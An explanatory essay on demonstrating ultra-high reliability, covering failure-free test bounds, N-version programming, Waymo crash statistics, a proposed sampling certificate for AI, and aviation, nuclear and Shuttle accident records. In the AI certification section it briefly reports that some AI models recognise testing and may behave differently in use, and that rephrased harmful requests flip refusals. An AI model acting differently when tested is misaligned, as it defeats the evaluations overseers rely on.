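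The recall shows how quickly airlines can remove a shared fault, and how many aircraft one update can put at risk. The fault is also hard to classify. It was a coding or design fault if Airbus's requirements called for protection that the new version failed to provide, and a requirements fault if they left that protection out. Thales, which makes the computer, said that the computer met Airbus's specifications and that Thales was not responsible for the software concerned.

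### Requirements faults and coding faults

In a 1993 study, *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems*, Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory traced the causes of 387 software errors from the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft and identified which errors could have affected safety. Most of the safety-related errors arose because the written requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed, or because programmers misunderstood how the software had to work with the rest of the system. Few were simple coding mistakes inside one part of the program.

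Engineers found all of these errors while testing the assembled software, after programmers had tested its parts separately and removed many coding mistakes. Lutz's result therefore shows which errors survive early checks, not which ones people make most often.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive found a similar pattern in industrial control systems. In *Out of Control*, it attributed 44% of 34 incidents to inadequate specifications and 15% to design and implementation. Most of the rest came from later changes, operation and maintenance. The sample is small and includes hardware, but the incidents all occurred in use.

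Coding faults can still be deadly. The Therac-25 had at least two, and some of the seven dangerous Shuttle faults were also mistakes in the code. In one of the Shuttle faults, a programmer left out two statements from the detailed design, so the program rejected an invalid entry from the crew but then acted on part of it. The Shuttle team caught this fault by checking the code again. Checking code against a design helps much less when the design itself is wrong, which is probably why requirements faults cause so many of the serious failures in well-checked software.

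### Can other projects match the best cases?

The Shuttle's software was small by today's standards. In SLDinfo's *Two Aerospace Eras Cross*, Orr guesses that Windows is more complicated, since people expect it to do far more. The Shuttle team also had one customer, one kind of vehicle and decades to improve the same program. Leveson adds that the computers had too little memory for NASA to keep adding features, so it had to control the requirements strictly.

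Leveson points to US government projects that, like the shuttle software, had a single customer and a large budget but still failed, including new systems for the tax authority, the FBI and air traffic control. She thinks the main difference was that NASA kept close control of the work, while other agencies left it to contractors. Good working conditions also encouraged experts to stay and teach newcomers. Even so, *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy*, a NASA presentation, reports that morale and staff turnover became problems between 1993 and 1998, when aerospace companies were merging.

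Program size is a harder obstacle. Holzmann, a software reliability expert at NASA, says that engineers don't know how to reliably remove every defect from a large program, even with exceptional effort. Cost also grows with size. At the Shuttle's yearly cost of $83 a line, maintaining the 100 million lines in a modern car would cost $8.3 billion a year. A company with ten million cars on the road would have to recover $830 a year per car.

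Most of a car's software doesn't need such care, because a fault in the radio should not affect the brakes. Aircraft designers use the same reasoning when they assign different levels to different functions. Rushby also recommends adding a small monitor that checks a complex system's behaviour and signals the rest of the aircraft to ignore that system if it breaks a safety rule. The monitor can be simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly.

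This works only if the critical parts stay separate from the rest. Modern aircraft increasingly run many functions on shared computers, and Rushby notes that hazards often arise from unexpected interactions between systems that designers thought were separate. Designers also have to choose the right rules for the monitor. A monitor for MCAS that relied on the same faulty sensor would not have detected the fault.

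## Whether very high reliability can be shown before a system is used

DO-178C does not measure how often software fails. The obvious way to measure this is to run a program for a long time and count its failures. This works well when occasional failures are acceptable, but for the most critical software the test would take too long to be practical.

### How long a failure-free test has to be

Suppose that a program fails at random, at a steady average rate of *r* failures per hour. Divide each hour into *n* short moments, so that the chance of a failure in any one moment is about *r*/*n*. To run for *t* hours without failing, the program has to get through *nt* moments in a row. The chance of this is

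(1 − *r*/*n*)<sup>*nt*</sup>,

which gets closer and closer to *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> as the moments get shorter (*e* is about 2.718).

Now suppose that engineers test the program for *t* hours and see no failures. They want the test to be long enough that a program with failure rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of passing it. So they set

*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *rt* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and therefore

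*t* ≈ 3/*r*.

A program with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to pass. Statisticians say the test has shown with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *r*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one copy running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
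| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

Even with a thousand copies running in parallel, each with different inputs, the test in the last row would take 342 years. If the program fails once during the test, the same confidence requires about 4.7/*r* hours in total instead of 3/*r*. If the programmers then repair the fault, the result is a new program with no test record of its own.

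The same formula applies to systems that act only on demand. Engineers could support the Sizewell B target of one failure per thousand demands by running about 3,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, which is a lot of work but possible.

Aircraft software may well meet its target of failing less than once in a billion hours, but nobody can establish that by testing it before it is used.

### Butler and Finelli on ways around the bound

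Engineers have tried to shorten the test in several ways. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), examined the main ones for NASA and concluded that none could reach the level that flight control requires. Their main example allows a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one failure in a billion hours. The average wait for a single failure would be ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the wait would be 114 years.

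Engineers can shorten testing by feeding inputs to the program faster than they would arrive in use, which helps a great deal if inputs are rare. Butler and Finelli calculate an expected test time of only 16 days for a system that receives one input a month, if each input can be tested in a tenth of a second. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second and uses most of its computer's capacity to handle them, so there is little waiting time to cut out. Engineers also have to check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

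*Reliability growth models* estimate how reliable the latest version of a program is from its history of failures and repairs. Programmers run the program until it fails, fix the fault and run it again. The gaps between failures tend to lengthen as they fix more faults, and the model extends this trend.

Butler and Finelli fitted a trend line to the failure rates of one program from an earlier experiment. The program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair, 0.26% after the third and 0.077% after the sixth. On the trend line, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. At ten inputs a second, their target for a ten-hour flight allows about 2.8 failures per 10<sup>15</sup> inputs, and the trend reaches that level after 23 repairs.

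However, programmers can't repair the 23rd fault until they find it. By then it would appear about once in 10<sup>14</sup> inputs, so at a tenth of a second per input, finding it would take 340,000 years on average. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last fault to be repaired would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures assume that the trend continues far beyond the experiment's data.

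### Several versions of the same program

The most promising way around the bound was *design diversity*, also called *N-version programming*. Separate teams write N versions of a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output.

The appeal is easy to see from the arithmetic. Suppose that each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and that the versions fail independently. The vote goes wrong only if at least two versions fail on the same input. There are three possible pairs, so the chance is about

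3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 3 × 10<sup>−12</sup>.

At one input per second, this is roughly one failure in 100 million hours. Engineers could test each version to the one-in-a-million level with three million inputs, which would take about five weeks. Testing the combined system directly to show its reliability would take around 30,000 years.

But if the three versions always fail on the same inputs, voting doesn't help, and the system will fail about every twelve days. It is more reasonable to assume that separate hardware parts fail independently, because engineers can give each part its own power supply and box. Programming mistakes come from human reasoning, and two people can reason wrongly in the same way.

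Seeing no shared failures in a test doesn't show that versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A one-year test has a 92% chance of showing no shared failures. Someone who then assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of over 300. To avoid this error, engineers would have to measure the rate of shared failures directly, which again takes billions of hours. Butler and Finelli therefore thought that experiments could disprove independence for programs of modest reliability, but could never establish it for extremely reliable ones.

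### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each to write a program for a simplified anti-missile system that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students all used the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it had passed 200 tests.

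They then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million randomly generated cases and compared the answers with those of a program that had already been through several million tests. Each case represented an unusual radar event, so they estimated that the million cases corresponded to about 20 years of use.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the cases, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two of the cases, eight programs failed.

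Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but the computers rounded their numbers, so the programs gave wrong answers in borderline cases. Programmers also had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two can lie in the same direction or in opposite directions, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility.

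About half the faults affected two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people get them wrong. Another possibility is that compilers and tests more easily catch mistakes that only one programmer makes, leaving the common ones. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so they didn't come from one set of teachers.

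Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result applied to this one problem and might not extend to others. The programs were also short, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees.

### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avižienis, who had championed N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise, not the real method. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a development process with requirements for diversity, rules that isolate the teams and protocols for communicating with them, to make the teams' work as independent as possible. The critics also thought 200 acceptance tests were too few. In a UCLA study that used the stricter process, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed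 from six programs before acceptance.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programmers had tested the programs themselves, and that the 200 tests only checked whether a program was fit for the experiment. Their programs failed less often than those in any of the UCLA studies that had published failure rates. The study with 82 faults had published no failure rates, so nobody could tell from it whether its programs failed independently. Counting identical faults doesn't show this either, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input.

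They also objected that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and told programmers which algorithms to use, which left the teams less room to produce different designs. Their own specification was six pages. One of the critics had worked on a NASA project that also found that failures were not independent. Its 20 programs were developed in much the same way as UCLA's.

Knight and Leveson had much better evidence about independence, since they and the NASA group had measured it and the UCLA study had not. But their data also show that diversity can be useful. A single program failed on an average of about 700 inputs in a million, while three programs voting together failed on an average of 40. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of roughly 17, which is a substantial gain, though full independence would have cut it to about one in a million.

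Diversity is also easier to use when a system can stop safely. In the Airbus A310, two different programs control the wing slats and flaps, and if they disagree for long enough, the system disconnects and the crew uses backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, a disagreement turns the signals red. These systems only need to detect that something is wrong, but they can miss an error if both programs make the same mistake.

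Writing several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as writing one. Large language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with N-version programming again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson's result is a reason to check these programs for shared mistakes. Versions written by one model may be less diverse than those written by 27 students, and even different models have often been trained on much of the same code.

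### What a clean record can show a Bayesian

Confidence levels describe how a test would treat good and bad programs, not how likely a particular program is to be good. Bayesian reasoning gives that probability by starting with a prior belief and updating it as evidence comes in. It also lets engineers include other evidence, such as the quality of the team, so it might seem to avoid the need for hundreds of thousands of years of testing.

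Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined this in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose that an observer has no idea how reliable a program is and treats all failure rates as equally likely. If the program then runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing works out as

*t* / (*t* + *s*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 99% chance of running for another ten hours without failing, a 50% chance of running for another thousand, and a 0.1% chance of running for another million. A failure-free record is therefore good evidence of reliability only over periods much shorter than the record itself.

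An observer who starts with more confidence can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of the support for that conclusion comes from the starting belief. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a program fails once in a billion hours and gives a 10% chance that it fails once in 10,000 hours. The program then runs for 100,000 hours without a failure. If it failed once in 10,000 hours, it would have had only a 0.005% chance of running that long without failing, so the engineer can now be almost certain that it fails once in a billion hours.

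But suppose that the other possibility was one failure in ten million hours. A program like that has a 99% chance of passing the same test, so the engineer's confidence in the better program becomes

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.901.

The test has raised the probability that the program is the better one from 90% to only 90.1%, even though the worse program would fail a hundred times as often. Testing is good at exposing bad programs, but it can hardly distinguish a very good program from an extraordinarily good one.

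Any claim of one failure in a billion hours would then have to rest on what the engineer believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered several grounds for such a belief, including experience with similar programs, good development methods and mathematical proof. They thought these were worth having, but that none could justify so extreme a number. An engineer can know that a careful process produces better software without knowing whether it produces one failure in ten million hours or one in a billion. They also concluded that people should be cautious about building systems that need more reliability than anyone can demonstrate.

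### The miles needed for self-driving cars

Human drivers kill people much more often than one hour in a billion, so a self-driving car has an easier standard to meet. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the failure-free bound to such cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans suffered about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car has a lower rate, its makers would need about

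3 / (1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years.

That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the makers would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling them, and that regulators would need other methods and rules that could adapt as evidence arrived.

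Injuries are far more common than deaths, so fewer miles are enough to compare them. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has its best evidence on injuries. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covers driving up to January 2025 with nobody at the wheel. It compares Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, on the same types of road and in similar vehicles. The crash data came from reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator, and the mileage came from Waymo.

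Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused an injury, set off an airbag or were suspected of causing a serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions. Those that caused an injury were 96% rarer (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those that set off an airbag were 91% rarer (76% to 98%). Waymo's published figures, which covered 127 million miles by September 2025, show about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death and about 80% fewer causing any injury.

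Waymo's own researchers did this work, but the crash reports are public, so others can repeat much of the analysis. Another study, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Insurance claims depend on who was responsible, so they avoid some of the problems of counting every crash, but this study wasn't independent either. Human drivers leave many minor injuries unreported, and the size of Waymo's advantage depends partly on how researchers correct for this.

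The confidence intervals are far from zero, though wide enough that the exact benefit is uncertain. Waymo's advantage over human drivers on injuries in these places is well supported.

Deaths are too rare to compare reliably over 127 million miles. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 1.4 deaths over that distance. A car as dangerous as a human driver would have about a one-in-four chance of covering it without a death, so even a perfect record would prove little. The national rate is also a poor comparison for city taxis because it includes fast rural roads, where crashes are more often fatal.

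A single death can change the calculation, even if the self-driving car did nothing wrong. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo taxi, and a person in another vehicle died. If researchers count every death in a crash that involved a Waymo car, one death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. If they leave out crashes that Waymo didn't cause, they also have to leave out crashes that human drivers didn't cause, which requires judging who was at fault in each crash. Researchers can infer from fewer serious injuries that there are probably fewer deaths too, since similar crashes cause both.

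### When past use counts as evidence

Waymo collected most of its evidence while already carrying passengers. Engineers call this "proven in use" evidence, and it can support stronger reliability claims than testing can. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 18 million hours annually. If the fleet had no failures for just under two years, that record could support a claim of less than one failure in ten million hours. Supporting a claim of less than one in a billion hours would still take 167 years without a failure.

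The argument works only if the software stays the same. The Shuttle's booster-timing fault came from a series of small changes, so earlier flights could not have revealed it. Waymo updates its software regularly, so its 127 million miles were driven by successive versions. They are better evidence of how well the company develops and checks its software than of how reliable the latest version is. The record is still useful if each version is usually at least as good as the one before, but someone has to show that the latest update did not make the software worse.

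A program's past record is also good evidence of its reliability only if the environment stays the same. The Ariane 5 reused a navigation program from the Ariane 4, which followed a different path and never produced the values that made the program fail on the newer rocket. The program's earlier successful flights were therefore no evidence about its new use. Waymo's record in Phoenix and San Francisco is weak evidence about driving on snow, and somewhat better evidence about driving in another dry city with wide streets.

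Finally, people have to notice failures when they occur. Hospitals that used the Therac-20 had no reason to suspect its race condition, because the interlocks kept the flaw from hurting anyone. Years of apparently safe use were evidence only about the program and the interlocks together. The problem is worse for a system whose mistakes look like good answers. A crash is hard to miss, but a wrong medical recommendation may go unrecorded because the patient was already ill.

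### A proposal to certify AI by sampling

Levy and Perl propose a statistical certificate that an AI developer would obtain before release. A regulator sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the conditions under which the system must meet it. The developer then samples the system's behaviour and calculates an upper limit on its failure rate. The system passes if this limit is no higher than the rate the regulator set. The tests don't require access to the inside of the model, which helps when a company keeps its model secret.

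One example is a car's emergency braking system, which uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians. The developer takes an image that the network classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, for example with glare or a scratched lens. For each copy, a method called RoMA records the highest score the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. A second method, gRoMA, repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for error.

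Levy and Perl set the limit at one failure in a billion hours, but they report no measured failure rate for the braking system and no sample size. They say that developers can calculate the sample size in advance with *Hoeffding's inequality*, a general formula for the error in an average. For a margin *m* and 99% confidence, it gives

*n* = ln 100 / (2*m*<sup>2</sup>).

A margin of one in a billion requires about 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> images, each with its own set of altered copies. At a billion images a second, this would take 73 years. Counting failures would need only 4.6 billion samples, if none of them failed, because that method makes use of how rare failures are. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's formula is conservative but don't work out what it would mean for their example.

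The developer can check that the bell curve fits the data near the middle, but has to assume that it also fits at the far end. An outcome with a one-in-a-billion chance lies about six standard deviations from the average, and a thousand samples will rarely include anything much beyond three. Butler and Finelli warned against this kind of extrapolation.

RoMA has done well in checks against exact answers. On small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, its estimates were within 1% of the true values, and in a trial with text it estimated 94.44% when the exact figure was 94.61%. But an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as one in a billion, so these checks don't show that RoMA can certify a rate that low.

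The units also differ, since the limit is in failures per hour and RoMA estimates failures per altered image. A braking system may process ten or more images a second, so its permitted failure rate per image could be tens of thousands of times lower than the hourly limit. But missing a pedestrian in one image may not matter if the system sees them in the next. To convert one rate into the other, the developer has to know how often the system fails on consecutive images, which is much like the problem with N-version programming.

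The proposal handles changes to the software well, but changes in the environment less well. Developers would have to repeat the test after every significant update, which would be practical because the test is automatic. The certificate covers only the alterations that the regulator listed, however, and Levy and Perl accept that it becomes invalid if conditions on the road change. They suggest a monitor that would bring the car to a safe state in unfamiliar conditions, but the monitor would need its own evidence of reliability.

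Wrong answers are easy to spot because people have labelled the test images. But gRoMA starts only from images that the network already classifies correctly, so its calculation leaves out any failure on an unaltered image, such as not recognising a pedestrian in a clear picture.

Language models are harder to certify in this way. When researchers introduced typing errors into text, the models' scores often failed the test for a normal distribution, so the formal guarantee no longer applied. Levy and Perl also cite a finding that small changes in the form of a harmful request can make leading models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. Some AI models can recognise when they are being tested, so a sample of their behaviour during testing may not represent what they do in use.

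Sampling could still be useful for less extreme targets. With 4,600 representative samples and no failures, a developer could show with 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses, without assuming a bell curve. Whether that is good enough depends on the use. Levy and Perl want regulators to set the standard publicly before testing begins, so that a developer can't choose it after seeing the results.

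## Accident rates in aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight

Nobody can test an airliner or a reactor long enough to show in advance that it will almost never fail. But after decades of use, people can count the accidents and compare the total with what designers and managers predicted.

### Airline safety since the 1960s

Arnold Barnett, who studies aviation safety at MIT, measures the risk of flying in passenger deaths per boarding. He prefers this to deaths per mile because it gives a passenger's chance of dying on a flight. The table shows his estimates, from MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, beside the numbers of jet flights from Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026).

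| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Jet flights in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | 8.3 million (1975) |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 11.2 million (1985) |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 15.8 million (1995) |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 23.3 million (2005) |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 30.7 million (2015) |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 35.2 million (2025) |

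Passengers' risk of death fell by a factor of 39, while the number of flights roughly quadrupled. Airlines carried nearly five billion passengers in 2025. At the 1968–1977 level of risk, about 14,000 of them would have died, but fewer than 400 did.

The risk of flying halves about every ten years. Barnett calls this an aerial version of Moore's Law, the observation that chips double in power about every 18 months. The comparison is generous, since chips improve about a hundredfold in ten years. But airline safety only had to outpace the growth in air traffic, and it did so easily.

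The fatal accident rate for jets fell fastest in the early years of jet travel. Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety* cites Boeing data showing a drop from over 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 to fewer than five in 1969.

Later aircraft have usually been safer than the ones they replaced. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports how often each type has been destroyed in a fatal accident. The rate was 0.87 per million departures for the earliest 737s, 0.27 for the next generation and 0.08 for the one after that. It rose to 0.27 for the 737 MAX because of its two crashes, though two events are too few to establish its long-run rate.

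### When the rate and the total disagree

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, reported in *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* that fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025. The fatal accident rate fell from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures. But deaths rose from 296 to 387, because Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787, crashed shortly after takeoff in June, killing 260 people.

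The result also depends on who is counting:

| Source | Fatal accidents in 2025 | Deaths | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | 4 | 387 | Scheduled flights by aeroplanes over 5,700 kg |
| IATA | 8 | 394 on board | Commercial flights, including charter and cargo, by jets and turboprops |
| Boeing | 3 | 67 on board, 16 others | Larger jets, leaving out Air India 171 |

IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents, up from seven (IATA, 2026). Boeing and Airbus both leave out the Air India crash because nobody has officially classified its cause yet. This rule is defensible for studying causes, but it removes most of the year's deaths.

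Even a fall from ten fatal accidents to four may be due to chance. If the true rate was the same in both years, each of the 14 accidents was about equally likely to happen in either year, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. The number of deaths varies even more. ICAO (2025) counted 72 in 2023, a quarter of the total for 2024.

Averages over several years are more informative. IATA's figures improved from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Boeing compares the last two decades and finds that the fatal accident rate fell by 60% while departures rose by 22%. The number of fatal accidents therefore changed by a factor of

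0.40 × 1.22 ≈ 0.49,

which means that it roughly halved.

Annual deaths have also fallen over the longer term. Euronews (2018), using figures from the Aviation Safety Network, reports 2,469 deaths in 1972, the worst year on record, and 44 in 2017, the best up to then. Only a partial, unofficial count exists for 2026. Travel Radar's *More fatal aviation accidents in 2026 but fewer deaths* (2026) lists 15 fatal accidents with 49 deaths up to 17 June, but only one of the accidents involved a commercial aircraft.

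### Reactor accidents against the designers' estimates

Engineers measure experience with nuclear power in *reactor-years*, each equal to one reactor running for one year. They estimate the chance of a serious accident with *probabilistic safety assessment*. They list events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, work out which safety systems would then have to fail, and combine the probabilities. One result is the *core damage frequency*, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor-year.

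*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compares estimated rates of core-damage accidents at nuclear reactors with the actual record. For typical reactors, the estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. By 2012, the world had accumulated about 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, so even the higher estimate implied only about one core-damage accident. There had been three (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), or five if the three damaged reactors at Fukushima are counted separately.

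Three accidents are enough to test some estimates but not others. If an estimate implies *m* accidents on average, the chance of seeing at least three is

1 − *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>(1 + *m* + *m*²/2).

At an average of one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, the expected number over 15,000 reactor-years is *m* = 1.5, and the chance of three or more is 19%. At one per 100,000, *m* is 0.15 and the chance falls to about 1 in 2,000. The record is therefore compatible with the most pessimistic of the usual estimates, but hardly with the most optimistic.

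The record doesn't give a precise accident rate either, because nuclear power has had so few accidents. Three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years is one per 5,000 reactor-years, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about one per 24,000 to one per 1,700. With 300 accidents at the same average rate, the interval would extend only about 12% either side of the estimate.

About 400 reactors have operated in most years since then without another meltdown, so the total is probably near 20,000 reactor-years. That would lower the observed rate to about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years. The count of three accidents is also open to dispute. It includes Chernobyl, whose design was very different from the reactors that the estimates describe, and leaves out smaller partial meltdowns, such as the one at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966.

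### The dispute over accident lists

Because there have been few meltdowns, some researchers also study smaller accidents. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 events at nuclear facilities that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of damage. They converted all losses to dollars, counting each death as $6 million, and concentrated on events that cost at least $20 million.

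Such events became much less common per reactor after the 1970s. The rate dropped significantly after Chernobyl and then levelled off at roughly one event a year for every 300 to 500 reactors, or about one a year worldwide. The median cost also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards.

But the largest accidents became larger relative to the rest. Wheatley and colleagues describe the costs after 1980 with a *Pareto distribution*, in which the chance that an accident costs more than *x* is proportional to

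1/*x*<sup>0.55</sup>.

An accident ten times as costly is only about 3.5 times rarer, so most of the total cost comes from a few disasters. Fukushima alone caused nearly 60% of the damage in the list. A long run of years with only small accidents would be weak evidence of the average cost per year.

One statistical model gave a 50% chance of a nuclear accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, and a 50% chance of one at least as costly as Three Mile Island within ten. No accident as costly as Three Mile Island occurred in those ten years, but a single missed 50% forecast is weak evidence against the model.

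Sornette and colleagues had earlier concluded that engineers' models underestimated the frequency of accidents costing over $1 billion by a factor of about 100. Risk modellers reply that the models' estimates and the accident record cover different things. Many assessments include only normal operation and faults that begin inside the plant. They also often treat each reactor on its own, whereas the tsunami at Fukushima disabled several at once. The modellers think their method is sound, but that people should apply it more broadly and stop treating a partial estimate as the total risk.

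This defence is fair to the method, but it also means that the published numbers were too low as estimates of total risk, which is how outsiders naturally understood them. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) points to another difficulty. An operating reactor has normally never had a core-damage accident, so its own history can't confirm the frequency engineers calculate for it.

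Engineers also object that reactors change after every major accident, so old accidents may be of little use for judging current plants. Three Mile Island led to full control-room simulators for training, and Fukushima led to designs that can cool a reactor for longer without mains power. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers find stable patterns even though their customers also learn from losses.

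The accident lists also have weaknesses. Researchers compiled them largely from published reports, and small accidents were probably less likely to be reported in earlier decades. The 2012 list of 99 events showed no significant change in how costs were distributed, while the larger 2015 list showed one. Even basic facts can be unclear. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) gives Fukushima a smaller radiation release than Three Mile Island, although Sornette and colleagues call the release at Three Mile Island small. The lists are better evidence that accidents became less frequent than of the exact odds of another Fukushima.

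Dollar costs also don't show how few people nuclear power has killed for the energy it supplies. Our World in Data, a research publication based in Oxford, estimates about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour for nuclear power and about 25 for coal, mostly from air pollution. The nuclear figure includes deaths from the evacuation at Fukushima. Adding the 4,000 eventual deaths that the World Health Organization projected among the people most exposed at Chernobyl would roughly double it, but it would still be hundreds of times lower than coal's.

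### The Space Shuttle and Feynman's two estimates

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in 1986. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that people at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. Feynman noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

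NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011. It lost Challenger on the 25th flight and Columbia on the 113th, and each accident killed seven people. That is one loss in about 68 flights, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1 in 550 to 1 in 19. The chance of at least two losses would have been 39% if the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 had been right, and about one in a million if the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 had been right.

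The managers had taken past success as evidence of safety. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but the Shuttles had returned, so NASA kept flying. On one flight the gas had eroded a seal a third of the way through, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong. He compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is "little comfort for the next". Peisert (2022) quotes this passage in *Unsafe at Any Clock Speed* and argues that software companies make a similar mistake when they put profit and new features ahead of security.

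The shuttle's 24 successful flights before the Challenger accident were weak evidence that it was safe. By the rule for failure-free tests, they ruled out only loss rates above about 1 in 8.

The loss of Columbia followed the same pattern. Insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck Shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. In January 2003, a piece of foam damaged Columbia's wing during launch, and the craft broke up during reentry two weeks later.

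### New rockets and mature ones

Feynman also reported that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 24. That included the first few flights of new designs, when engineers were still discovering mistakes. He thought 1 in 50 was a more reasonable figure for mature rockets, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100.

Four of the first 14 flights of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket failed completely or left satellites in the wrong orbit, compared with one of the remaining 103. The 14th flight, one of those four, was the first launch of a more powerful version, so a major change to a proven design can bring back some of the early risk.

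SpaceX's first rocket, the Falcon 1, failed on its first three flights. Its successor, the Falcon 9, had flown over 400 times by the end of 2024 and lost its main payload in flight only twice. Another Falcon 9 exploded on the launch pad. After the second in-flight loss, in July 2024, SpaceX identified a cracked line in the upper stage and resumed flights in about two weeks. It helped that SpaceX launched often and that most flights carried satellites rather than people. NASA put two astronauts aboard the Shuttle on its first flight into space, so it could not learn from early failures without risking astronauts' lives.

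### What went with falling accident rates

| | Airliners | Nuclear reactors | Space Shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in use | About 30,000 jets | About 400 | At most four at a time |
| Opportunities to learn | Dozens of accidents a year, most without deaths | About one accident a year costing over $20 million | Two losses, 17 years apart |
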